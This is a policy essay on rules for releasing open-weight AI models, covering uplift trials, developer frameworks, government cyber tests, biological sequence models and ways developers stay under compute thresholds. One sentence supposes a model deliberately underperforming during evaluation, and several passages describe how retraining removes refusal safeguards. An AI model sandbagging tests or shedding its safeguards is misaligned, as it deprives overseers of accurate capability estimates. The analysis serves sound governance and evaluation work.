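In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that stand in for part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

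Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a standard 95% interval for the effect of the models runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The trial therefore can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. Reliably detecting a doubling would have taken around 320 people in each group.

The results also suggested a small benefit from using models. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants were novices, so the result may not apply to trained biologists, and the models date from mid-2025.

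A regulator who restricted models based only on their scores on test questions would probably have restricted some that gave novices little practical help. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect, so it offers only weak reassurance about a release that nobody can reverse.

### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the usual reasoning. It starts with a threat scenario, which is a plausible way a model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework then describes the ability that would make the scenario much more likely. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate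 whole attacks against reasonably well-protected targets.

Nobody can measure such a description directly, so OpenAI picks automated tests as stand-ins and decides in advance which scores, called "indicative thresholds," suggest that a model may have reached the level. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a level, but a high score does not establish that it has. A high score can lead to slower and more expensive checks, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies.

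The last step is a safety margin. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. One could write a rule with a margin as

treat the level as reached if u + g ≥ T

where u is the top of the statistical interval around the measured score, g is the expected gain from retraining and better tools, and T is the indicator score. Suppose T is completing a cyber range in 50% of runs, and g is 10 percentage points. A model that completes one run in ten has a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%, so u + g is 55% and the rule treats the level as reached. If the model completes ten runs in a hundred, the interval ends at about 18%, and it stays well below the line. The model's measured success rate is the same in both cases, so a developer confident in its model would have good reason to pay for more runs.

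OpenAI applies its margin less mechanically. It has treated models as having reached a level because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). While testing continued, it paused any work on Astra where that work did not meet stricter security requirements. In September, OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached Critical. Under the framework, if a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI would either find a way around the problem or assume a conservative upper estimate of the model's capability.

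An internal group of OpenAI leaders weighs all the evidence rather than relying on any single score. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, who make the final decision. This lets OpenAI discount a flawed test, but it makes the rule harder for outsiders to check.

A dispute over an earlier model shows that whether safeguards are required can depend on how the framework is read. Fortune (2026) reports that after GPT-5.3-Codex reached High in cybersecurity, outside safety experts said OpenAI had skipped required safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to operate independently over long periods. The framework uses that phrase when describing the risk, but its separate list of safeguards states the requirement without it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite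 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

### Release rules at OpenAI, Meta and a Chinese institute

OpenAI's rule comes close to banning open release at the High level. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before anyone outside the company can use it. The framework's examples include refusals that withstand attempts to get around them, monitoring that catches malicious users, and access restricted to trusted people. None of these would reliably last after an open release. When OpenAI decides to publish the weights of a model it already offers as a service, it must also do a new assessment if the old one no longer fits.

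Since then, OpenAI has added more checks for models it runs itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public. As access widens, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls around the model. An open release would remove those controls while making access unlimited.

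Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 also starts from threat scenarios but relies more on comparing the model with other tools. A model is high-risk if it would significantly help someone carry out a scenario, and Meta would keep such a model inside the company until it had reduced the risk. A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk, in which case Meta would stop development. A model does not uniquely enable an attack that people could already carry out with other tools.

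Outsiders may not be able to see how a company applies the framework it publishes. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models at the time without publishing an assessment against its own framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publish one.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each kind of risk. A model below the yellow line is suitable for routine deployment, and one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. At the red line, developers should suspend development or deployment. The yellow line would therefore be the practical limit for open release, unless the safeguards still worked after the weights were published.

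| Framework | Result that blocks or restricts release | Consequence for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | High ability without sufficient safeguards | Nearly a ban at High, since few safeguards would last |
| Meta, 2025 | Significant help toward a threat scenario | Weights stay private until Meta reduces the risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Crossing the yellow line restricts; the red line suspends | Open release fits only below yellow, unless safeguards last |

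These frameworks bind only the organisations that adopt them. Z.ai helped write Tse and colleagues' guidance for open-weight models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it released in June 2026. More generally, Özcan and colleagues write that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after little testing.

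### Testing what a model could become

A test of a closed model can include the safeguards its developer will keep in place. Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a test of an open-weight model should measure what a capable and determined user could turn it into. OpenAI's framework requires testers to use a version that almost never refuses, give it the best available tools and, if the company plans to publish the weights, retrain it as an attacker might.

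A release rule has to specify how much money, data and skill testers should assume an attacker has. If they assume a hobbyist with one computer, they may miss what a well-funded group could do. If they assume a group with the budget of a leading AI company, almost any model looks dangerous, but such a group could probably train a similar model itself.

The safeguards most likely to count are those that leave the model without the dangerous ability, such as removing hazardous documents from the training data. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge relevant to biological weapons and used less than 1% of training compute, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems more durable when it covers a whole scientific field rather than a narrow topic. It suits cybersecurity less well because attackers and defenders need much of the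 same knowledge.

OpenAI published the best-known test of a modified model in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before testing it. They trained one version on biological tasks with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text. They then compared both versions with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from other companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot.

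The retrained versions did worse in both fields than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High level. gpt-oss raised the best biological ability available among open-weight models slightly, if at all. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The first comparison depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly. If o3 was just over the High level, gpt-oss could have been very close to that level, since it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. Casper and colleagues point out that the study also found little benefit from filtering the training data, though other teams have had better results.

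OpenAI asked outside experts, including the evaluation organisation METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, to review the method. According to OpenAI's model card, the experts made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the experts considered most urgent. It added a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures and described more clearly the attacker it had in mind. The experts also wanted stronger agent software in all the tests and similar retraining of competing open models, but OpenAI did neither in full. Retraining the competing models would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look less significant, while stronger agent software might have made every model look more dangerous.

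"Worst case" is therefore a generous name for the result. It was the most that one skilled team achieved with the methods of mid-2025.

### British and American tests of open models

In July 2026, AISI published a comparison of the cyber abilities of open and closed models. Each model attempted 70 short tasks. A technically trained person without security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for a decade or more of experience. Models had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

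On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the range, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind closed models on the short tasks. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

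AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The results also don't show whether a model stops because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it has lost track of a long plan. An attacker could keep the model on track by guiding it, so a rule based only on unaided runs might underestimate how dangerous some models are.

CAISI had already tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks with non-public questions (CAISI, 2026). It combined the results on a scale on which each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so V4 Pro would solve a task about 24% of the time if Opus 4.6 solves it half the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

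The agency reported in July that GLM-5.2 had general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported joint results.

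| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws where the model could run its own code | Not given here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed runs | Not given here | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

A release rule based on Kimi K3's average run would treat the model as getting about halfway through the attack, but a rule based on its best run would treat it as capable of completing the attack. The best run is closer to an attacker's situation, because someone with the weights can keep trying. If each run has a 10% chance of success and the runs are independent, 22 runs give a 90% chance of completing the attack at least once.

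The two institutes published these results four days before Moonshot released the weights. A release rule would have to work at that point, but the results had no legal force. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models did not cover open ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

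### Weak elicitation, cost and conflicting results

None of these government evaluations was a worst-case test like the one OpenAI tried with gpt-oss. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but it left in place the refusals that developers had trained into all the models. In its GLM-5.2 report, it says it did not test any version with those refusals removed. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. The scores are useful for comparing models as published, but a release rule would need to add a margin because modified versions could be more capable.

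Refusals can also distort a comparison. The Next Web reports that the safety organisation SaferAI could not finish a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build an exploit in CAISI's technical tests. These results are compatible if GLM-5.2's refusals depend mainly on a request's stated purpose.

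Even the same benchmark can give different results for one model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24% in the later comparison with Kimi K3, so it would have fallen below a 23% cutoff in the first and above it in the second. The results for V4 Pro differ more because the tests were different. DeepSeek's own evaluations put the model about two months behind the leading American models, CAISI's put it eight months behind, and AISI's short cyber tasks put it five months behind.

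CAISI's general estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (90% against 91%), but scored well below it on a private test in which models translate software from one programming language to another (44% against 60%). For a release decision, an independent tester should fix the tests in advance, so that the developer cannot pick them after seeing the scores.

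The computing for these tests costs little. At the prices AISI used, a full run on the range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten runs with GLM-5.2 cost less than $500. Building the range and paying experts to interpret the results cost much more, and a laboratory trial also requires recruiting, training and supervising participants.

Prices also affect what counts as a fair comparison. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. For $1,000, someone could run Opus 4.6 on the range 11 times, GLM-5.2 21 times and V4 Pro about 840 times. A test with both a token limit and a dollar limit would show whether the extra runs help.

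### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk depends on what people could already do without the new model. For a particular kind of attack, one can write it as

added harm = n × (p1 − p0) × h

where n is the number of attempts, p1 is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the new model, p0 is the chance with everything already available, and h is the harm from one success. If 1,000 groups attempt an attack and the model raises their chance of success from 2% to 2.5%, the release leads to five more successful attacks. (It might also encourage more groups to try, which would add to the total.) An uplift trial estimates p1 − p0 directly, while a benchmark score has to stand in for it.

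The government comparisons with closed models show how long defenders may have before an ability becomes available without safeguards, which AISI presents as preparation time. But an attacker whom Anthropic would block cannot count on having access to Mythos Preview, so its 57.2% on ExploitBench is a poor baseline for an open release. Kimi K3 scored 8 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2, the nearest suitable baseline, and also completed a full simulated attack within AISI's limit.

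That baseline rises with each release. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. By July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had each raised the best available level of some ability. Suppose a rule allows any open-weight model that scores no more than 10 points above the best existing one on ExploitBench. Starting from Kimi K3's 32%, developers could release models at 42%, 52% and then 62%. Each release would stay within the limit, but after the third, anyone could download a model that scores higher on that test than Mythos Preview did.

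OpenAI's framework has both a fixed and a moving baseline. It defines the High level for biology relative to the tools available in 2021, so the level does not become harder to reach when other companies publish strong models. A separate clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition makes the clause hard to use for an open release, because releasing a second set of unprotected weights would be no more protective than releasing the first.

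A regulator could use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability, and the moving one to decide whether withholding another model with that ability would still prevent any harm. To stop small increases in capability from adding up across releases, the regulator could compare each new model with the best open-weight model on a set date, and move that date only after checking that defences had caught up. In biology the date might have to stay the same for years, because Amodei expects defences there to take that long.

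## Do small biological models escape the general thresholds?

Some AI models work with protein or DNA sequences instead of human language. Biologists write a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, as a string in a 20-letter alphabet, and they write DNA with four letters. Developers train these models much as they train language models, by hiding some of the letters and adjusting the model until it predicts them well. The model learns from this which sequences tend to occur in living things.

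One use is judging mutations. A common score is

score = log(p_new / p_old)

where p_old is the probability the model gives to the original amino acid at some position, and p_new is the probability it gives to the replacement. If a model gives 40% to the original amino acid in an enzyme and 2% to the replacement, the score is −3.0 (using natural logarithms), which suggests that the mutation would probably damage the enzyme. Other models predict a protein's folded shape, design new proteins or predict how well a drug binds to its target. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that these uses overlap. Researchers have adapted AlphaFold 2, built to predict the shape of proteins, to predict which mutations disrupt human ones.

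The same abilities could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The main worry about chatbots is that they could help a novice do what experts can already do. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some biological tools could instead advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. He also thinks that most biological tools pose limited risks and that novices are unlikely to use them successfully without help.

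### Small by every general measure

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Where developers reported enough to estimate training compute, it ranged from about 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The top of that range is a tenth of the EU threshold and 1% of the American one. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, is among the largest. It has 40 billion parameters, which is 2% of the two-trillion-parameter threshold in China's draft.

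Training a biological tool with more compute might not bring it under the EU Act. The Act's threshold applies to general-purpose models, and Halstead points out that some potentially risky tools perform only a narrow set of biological tasks.

Lowering the thresholds would solve only part of the problem, because compute is a worse guide to ability in biology than in language. Epoch AI thinks the availability and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. Ability also depends heavily on the model's design. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised models such as AlphaFold, so ranking models by compute partly sorts them by type.

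General benchmarks such as MMLU don't help either, because a model that takes in a protein sequence and returns a shape or a score cannot answer their questions. Biological models have their own benchmarks, such as ProteinGym, which compares a model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. But a high score doesn't identify a dangerous model, since drug developers want high scores too, and an average over many kinds of protein is a poor measure of performance on the few that matter for safety.

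Dangerous-capability tests may also be harder to run on biological tools than on chatbots. A chatbot test usually checks whether the model can supply information that experts already have. To find out whether a biological tool can design a new virus, Halstead writes, testers might have to generate the design and then make the virus to see if it works, which would be dangerous and expensive. He recommends that governments start by reviewing published research on what existing tools can do. Few developers publish their own risk assessments. Epoch AI found documented assessments for 2.5% of the models it reviewed, or about 30, and 60% of those were frontier language models.

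### A line a thousand times lower

The 2023 American order had a separate threshold for biology, requiring companies to report any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations. The order does not explain the figure. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, gives the most likely reason: biological design tools have narrower uses and training data than large language models, so training a highly capable and dangerous one takes less computing power.

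The general threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered no biological model at the time. The largest, xTrimoPGLM-100B, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of protein data, so its training compute was 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is six times the biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP but 0.6% of the general one. Epoch AI compares it in scale to GPT-3, a language model released three years earlier.

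| Model | Main training data | Estimated training compute | Above the biological line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| ESM3 | Proteins | Over 10^23 | Yes |
| Galactica-120B | Text, with some biological data | Over 10^23 | Disputed |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes, but the order had ended |

Developers had to report very few of these models. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap finished training xTrimoPGLM in June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, is the clearest example of a model the order could have covered. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, and published its weights, code and training data. The estimate for Evo 2 assumes that the largest version trained on all 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA.

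Galactica's status depends on the word "primarily". Halstead counts it as above the line, but Epoch AI thinks it probably fell outside the clause, because less than half of its training data was biological. A developer could have used the same gap for a much bigger model. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would typically use around ten trillion tokens. The main public databases hold about seven billion protein sequences, or 2.1 trillion tokens if the sequences average 300 amino acids. The developer could include all of them and the training data would still be about four-fifths text, so the model's reporting threshold would be 10^26 FLOP.

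Models built on other models could also stay below the threshold. About one in five models in Epoch AI's newer database started from an existing model, most often one of the ESM-2 family. Specialising such a model adds little compute, and none of the ESM-2 models is among those above 10^23.

No American rule has replaced the clause since its revocation. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a short hackathon project, reviewed 14 American and four British policies and found none with an enforceable trigger that applies when an AI model produces a protein design. The closest rules start to apply when someone orders synthetic DNA.

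### RAND's index

In 2025 the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that ranks biological tools without relying on compute. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers built it. They defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools through literature searches and expert suggestions. They narrowed these to 57 at the frontier of their fields and gave each a composite score based on its abilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability.

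The scores put 13 tools in the "Red" group, for which the researchers recommended action, and 15 in the "Amber" group, which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says 61.5% of the high-risk tools were fully open source, which is eight of the 13.

That share partly reflects the scoring method, which counts availability. An open tool can land in the Red group when a closed tool with the same abilities would not. This is sensible for finding which existing tools need attention, but a release rule would have to score abilities separately from availability, because the developer has not yet decided whether to make the tool available.

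The index also rests on expert judgment about harm that nobody has observed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, sorts biological AI into tiers by a similar mix of capability, accessibility and consequences, and describes those tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated scoring system. The same caution applies to RAND's colours.

It remains unclear whether the riskier tools used more compute. Neither Zakaria's presentation nor RAND's summary compares risk with compute. The index doesn't name its 57 tools, probably to avoid directing attackers to the most dangerous ones, so outsiders can't match its scores with Epoch AI's compute estimates. RAND could publish the correlation without naming any tools, which would be the most direct test of a biological compute threshold. Zakaria says many biological tools need only modest compute and open data,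 so a low FLOP count is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

### Triggers based on training data

If data limits what a biological model can do, a rule could be based on the data instead. The simplest version would let a developer publish a model's weights only if the training data left out certain material, such as data on viruses that infect humans. Some developers already leave out similar material voluntarily. The training data for Evo 2 excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and the training data for the open version of ESM3 excludes many viral proteins.

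In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained protein models of the same design with and without viral proteins. The models trained without them did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the gap on viral proteins grew with model size. Each filtered model had the same number of parameters and training tokens as its unfiltered counterpart, so a rule based on compute or parameters would have treated the two as identical.

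The largest had three billion parameters and trained on about 315 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Even the 2023 order's threshold for biological models is 17 times higher, so it would not have covered either version.

But Maiwald and colleagues found that further training could restore the lost performance, given relevant data and modest resources. A developer who publishes filtered weights therefore cannot assume that the model will stay weak on viruses, and a release rule should not treat the exclusion as permanent. The experiments measured general prediction tasks, so they don't show that either version could help anyone build a weapon.

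Keeping the most sensitive data out of circulation might make exclusion more durable. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Controls are tighter for data more likely to teach a model what makes a virus dangerous to people.

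At the higher levels, approved scientists would work inside a secure computing facility and could not take the data away. They also could not export the weights of a model trained on the facility's most hazardous data. In effect, this would ban the open release of such models because of their training data, whatever their size. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such controls could make it easier to publish other models, because people who download the weights would lack the data needed to add the missing abilities.

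The proposal concentrates on newly created data, so it would do little about data that is already public. It also assumes that a model learns a dangerous ability mainly from closely related data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels would need revision if large models can generalise from less sensitive data, and that some models already predict viral fitness without the kind of data they consider most concerning.

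A developer's claim to have excluded viral data is also hard to verify, because a file of weights doesn't list what the model trained on. Epoch AI found that 46% of developers share their training data, and a regulator would have to inspect the records of the rest. The regulator could also compare a model's results on viral and non-viral proteins. An unexpectedly good result on viral proteins would be a reason to look more closely at the developer's claim.

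### What science would lose

A model that knows little about viruses is less useful to virologists. Predicting how a virus will change could help someone make it more dangerous, but it also helps vaccine developers prepare for new variants. Since filtering in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments barely affected performance on other proteins, it would mostly hinder researchers who study infectious disease. Halstead thinks it is hard to reduce misuse of these tools without somewhat hindering benign uses.

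Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that open access to biological data speeds up discovery and lets scientists check each other's work. They want the restricted categories defined narrowly, and they would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when rapid sharing can save lives. Their safeguards would still slow research. Institutions often resist detailed access logs as an administrative burden, and automated risk checks can block legitimate work.

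A low compute threshold affects much the same people. Universities can't afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of 10^23 FLOP cost about $70,000. A well-funded university group could afford that, although a real run can cost far more. For example, xTrimoPGLM's developers used 768 A100 chips for more than five months, which at full speed would have supplied nearly six times the compute needed to train the model. Universities produce most of the biological models in Epoch AI's database, and few universities have the legal and safety staff of a company like OpenAI.

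Managed access would preserve more of a tool's scientific value than withholding it altogether. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends setting a risk level for each tool, checking that users of the riskier ones are legitimate, and having funders help pay for hosting. Scientists could use a sensitive model without downloading it, though they would lose some freedom to modify it and would depend on the host to keep it running.

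### One number for every model

No single compute threshold would work for both language and biological models. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover Llama-3 8B and BLOOM, two language models that are now unremarkable, while a threshold of 10^26 would miss every biological model in Epoch AI's data. The 2023 order was right to set two thresholds, but the lower one only adjusted for the smaller scale of biological training runs. It applied equally to models of the same size whether or not they were trained on viral proteins.

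It would be better to screen models first by their training data and what they are built to predict. A developer can state both before training with almost no effort or expense, as with a compute estimate. A tool trained to predict the properties of human pathogens could then go to expert review even if training it took only 10^20 FLOP, while a large model for designing industrial enzymes could be published without review. The 10^23 FLOP threshold could remain as a fallback for large general-purpose biological models whose uses are hard to foresee.

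Even then, a rule that assesses models one at a time could miss what several can do together. Zakaria warns that risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose model that can plan and automate the work. Halstead expects that such systems could eventually let novices use tools that now require programming and scientific training. A language model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and a biological model trained with 5 × 10^22 would each fall below every compute threshold discussed here, including the revoked one. Anyone could download both and connect them, even if neither developer had tested the combination.

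## How do developers stay under a line, and which rule designs prevent it?

A developer whose model is close to a trigger can avoid it by changing the measured number, the model or the release date. Splitting one training run into two on paper is evasion, because it lowers the number without reducing the model's abilities. Removing a dangerous ability from the model is an honest redesign that achieves the rule's purpose. Publishing before the rule takes effect changes only the timing, but nobody can reverse an open release.

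### Responses to China's draft

China's draft export rules exclude technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to rush out models above the thresholds before the catalogue becomes final, as ChinaTalk points out. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the interim registration duty already applies, even to exports under way, which narrows this gap a little. Six days after the duty began, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The report shows that registration can be quick, but not that either company hurried a release.

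A company could also wait for the commerce ministry to remove its technology from the catalogue. The ministry said, in answers IT之家 reprinted, that it would remove technologies once they were no longer advanced. Waiting is usually less of a safety problem than rushing, because people can probably download similar models by then.

Other companies changed their models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both releases followed the proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If the models lack those abilities, the redesign reduces the danger. If the companies only trained the models to refuse, anyone with the weights could undo the change. A compute or parameter threshold would not have encouraged either response, because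 neither changes a model's training compute or parameter count.

A model can also stay below a threshold without its developer trying to avoid it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and that the company says it matches models with two to three trillion. Z.ai was also planning a successor with roughly three trillion parameters, so it was not trying to stay under China's two-trillion threshold. But if its claim is right, the threshold misses a model as capable as some of those it covers, and punishing evasion would not fix that.

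### What counts as one model's compute

If a rule counts each training run separately, a company can stay under a 10^26 FLOP threshold by training a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and later training it with another 7 × 10^25, although the finished model took 1.4 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the 2023 US executive order did not specify whether later training counted. The EU AI Act includes later training because it counts the cumulative total.

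Cumulative counting stops this kind of splitting but can cover far too many models. If a base model is above the threshold and every addition counts, then every modified version is above it too, even though most fine-tuning adds very little compute. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting later training only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one run or several. They use a scaling law in which a model's loss falls with compute to the power of −0.15:

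1.144^(−0.15) ≈ 0.98

Using 14.4% more compute reduces the loss by about 2%. Measured losses vary by about 1%, so 2% is treated as the smallest improvement one can be confident about, and the compute figure is rounded up to 15%.

This test is reasonable for judging whether a model has improved overall but poor for judging whether it has become more dangerous, because fine-tuning usually aims at particular skills. The paper itself cites a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A developer could add a good deal of cyber training and stay well below 15%.

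A developer can also stay under a line by adding untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Cumulative counting would include both stages, but the total could still be below 10^26 for a model that would have needed 10^26 from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^25 for enlarged models in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. The cautious figure is based on the 76% saving, which comes from an image-recognition model. The largest saving they cite for a language model is about 60%, which would put the threshold at 4 × 10^25.

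In reinforcement learning, developers can also use an older model to teach a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos cite ten- to fifteenfold savings for matching the older model and two- to fivefold savings for surpassing it. These results come from reinforcement-learning agents, so they may not hold for language models. As with distillation, the older model's training compute would not normally count towards the new one's total. A separate discount for every such technique would soon become unmanageable, so it would be simpler to lower the general threshold as methods improve.

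For combined models, a rule should count shared training once and then add each model's additional training. Cohere warns that adding up the compute of every component can exaggerate the risk, while counting each component separately can miss what they do together. Suppose a company starts with a base model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, uses another 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train each of four specialists from it, and then merges them. The merged model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but adding up four complete models gives 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP because the base is counted four times.

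Pistillo and Villalobos would also convert unusually heavy use of compute to run a model into an equivalent amount of training compute. Under their conversion, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with a thousand times the usual compute per request would count as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. They expect the cost of running models this way to discourage developers from using the method to avoid a threshold. That deterrent is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer doesn't pay for the compute its users consume.

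### One modified model under five clauses

Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company trains it further with 10^25 FLOP. The total is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the added compute is 25% of the original.

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for both the original model and the modification. Here the total is half of California's threshold, so the law does not treat the result as a frontier model. If the original had taken 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the result would be a frontier model. Even then, the law's definition of a frontier developer refers to a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a company that supplied only the last 10^25 FLOP could argue that it is not one. California could prevent this argument by stating that the original model's compute counts as used by the modifier.

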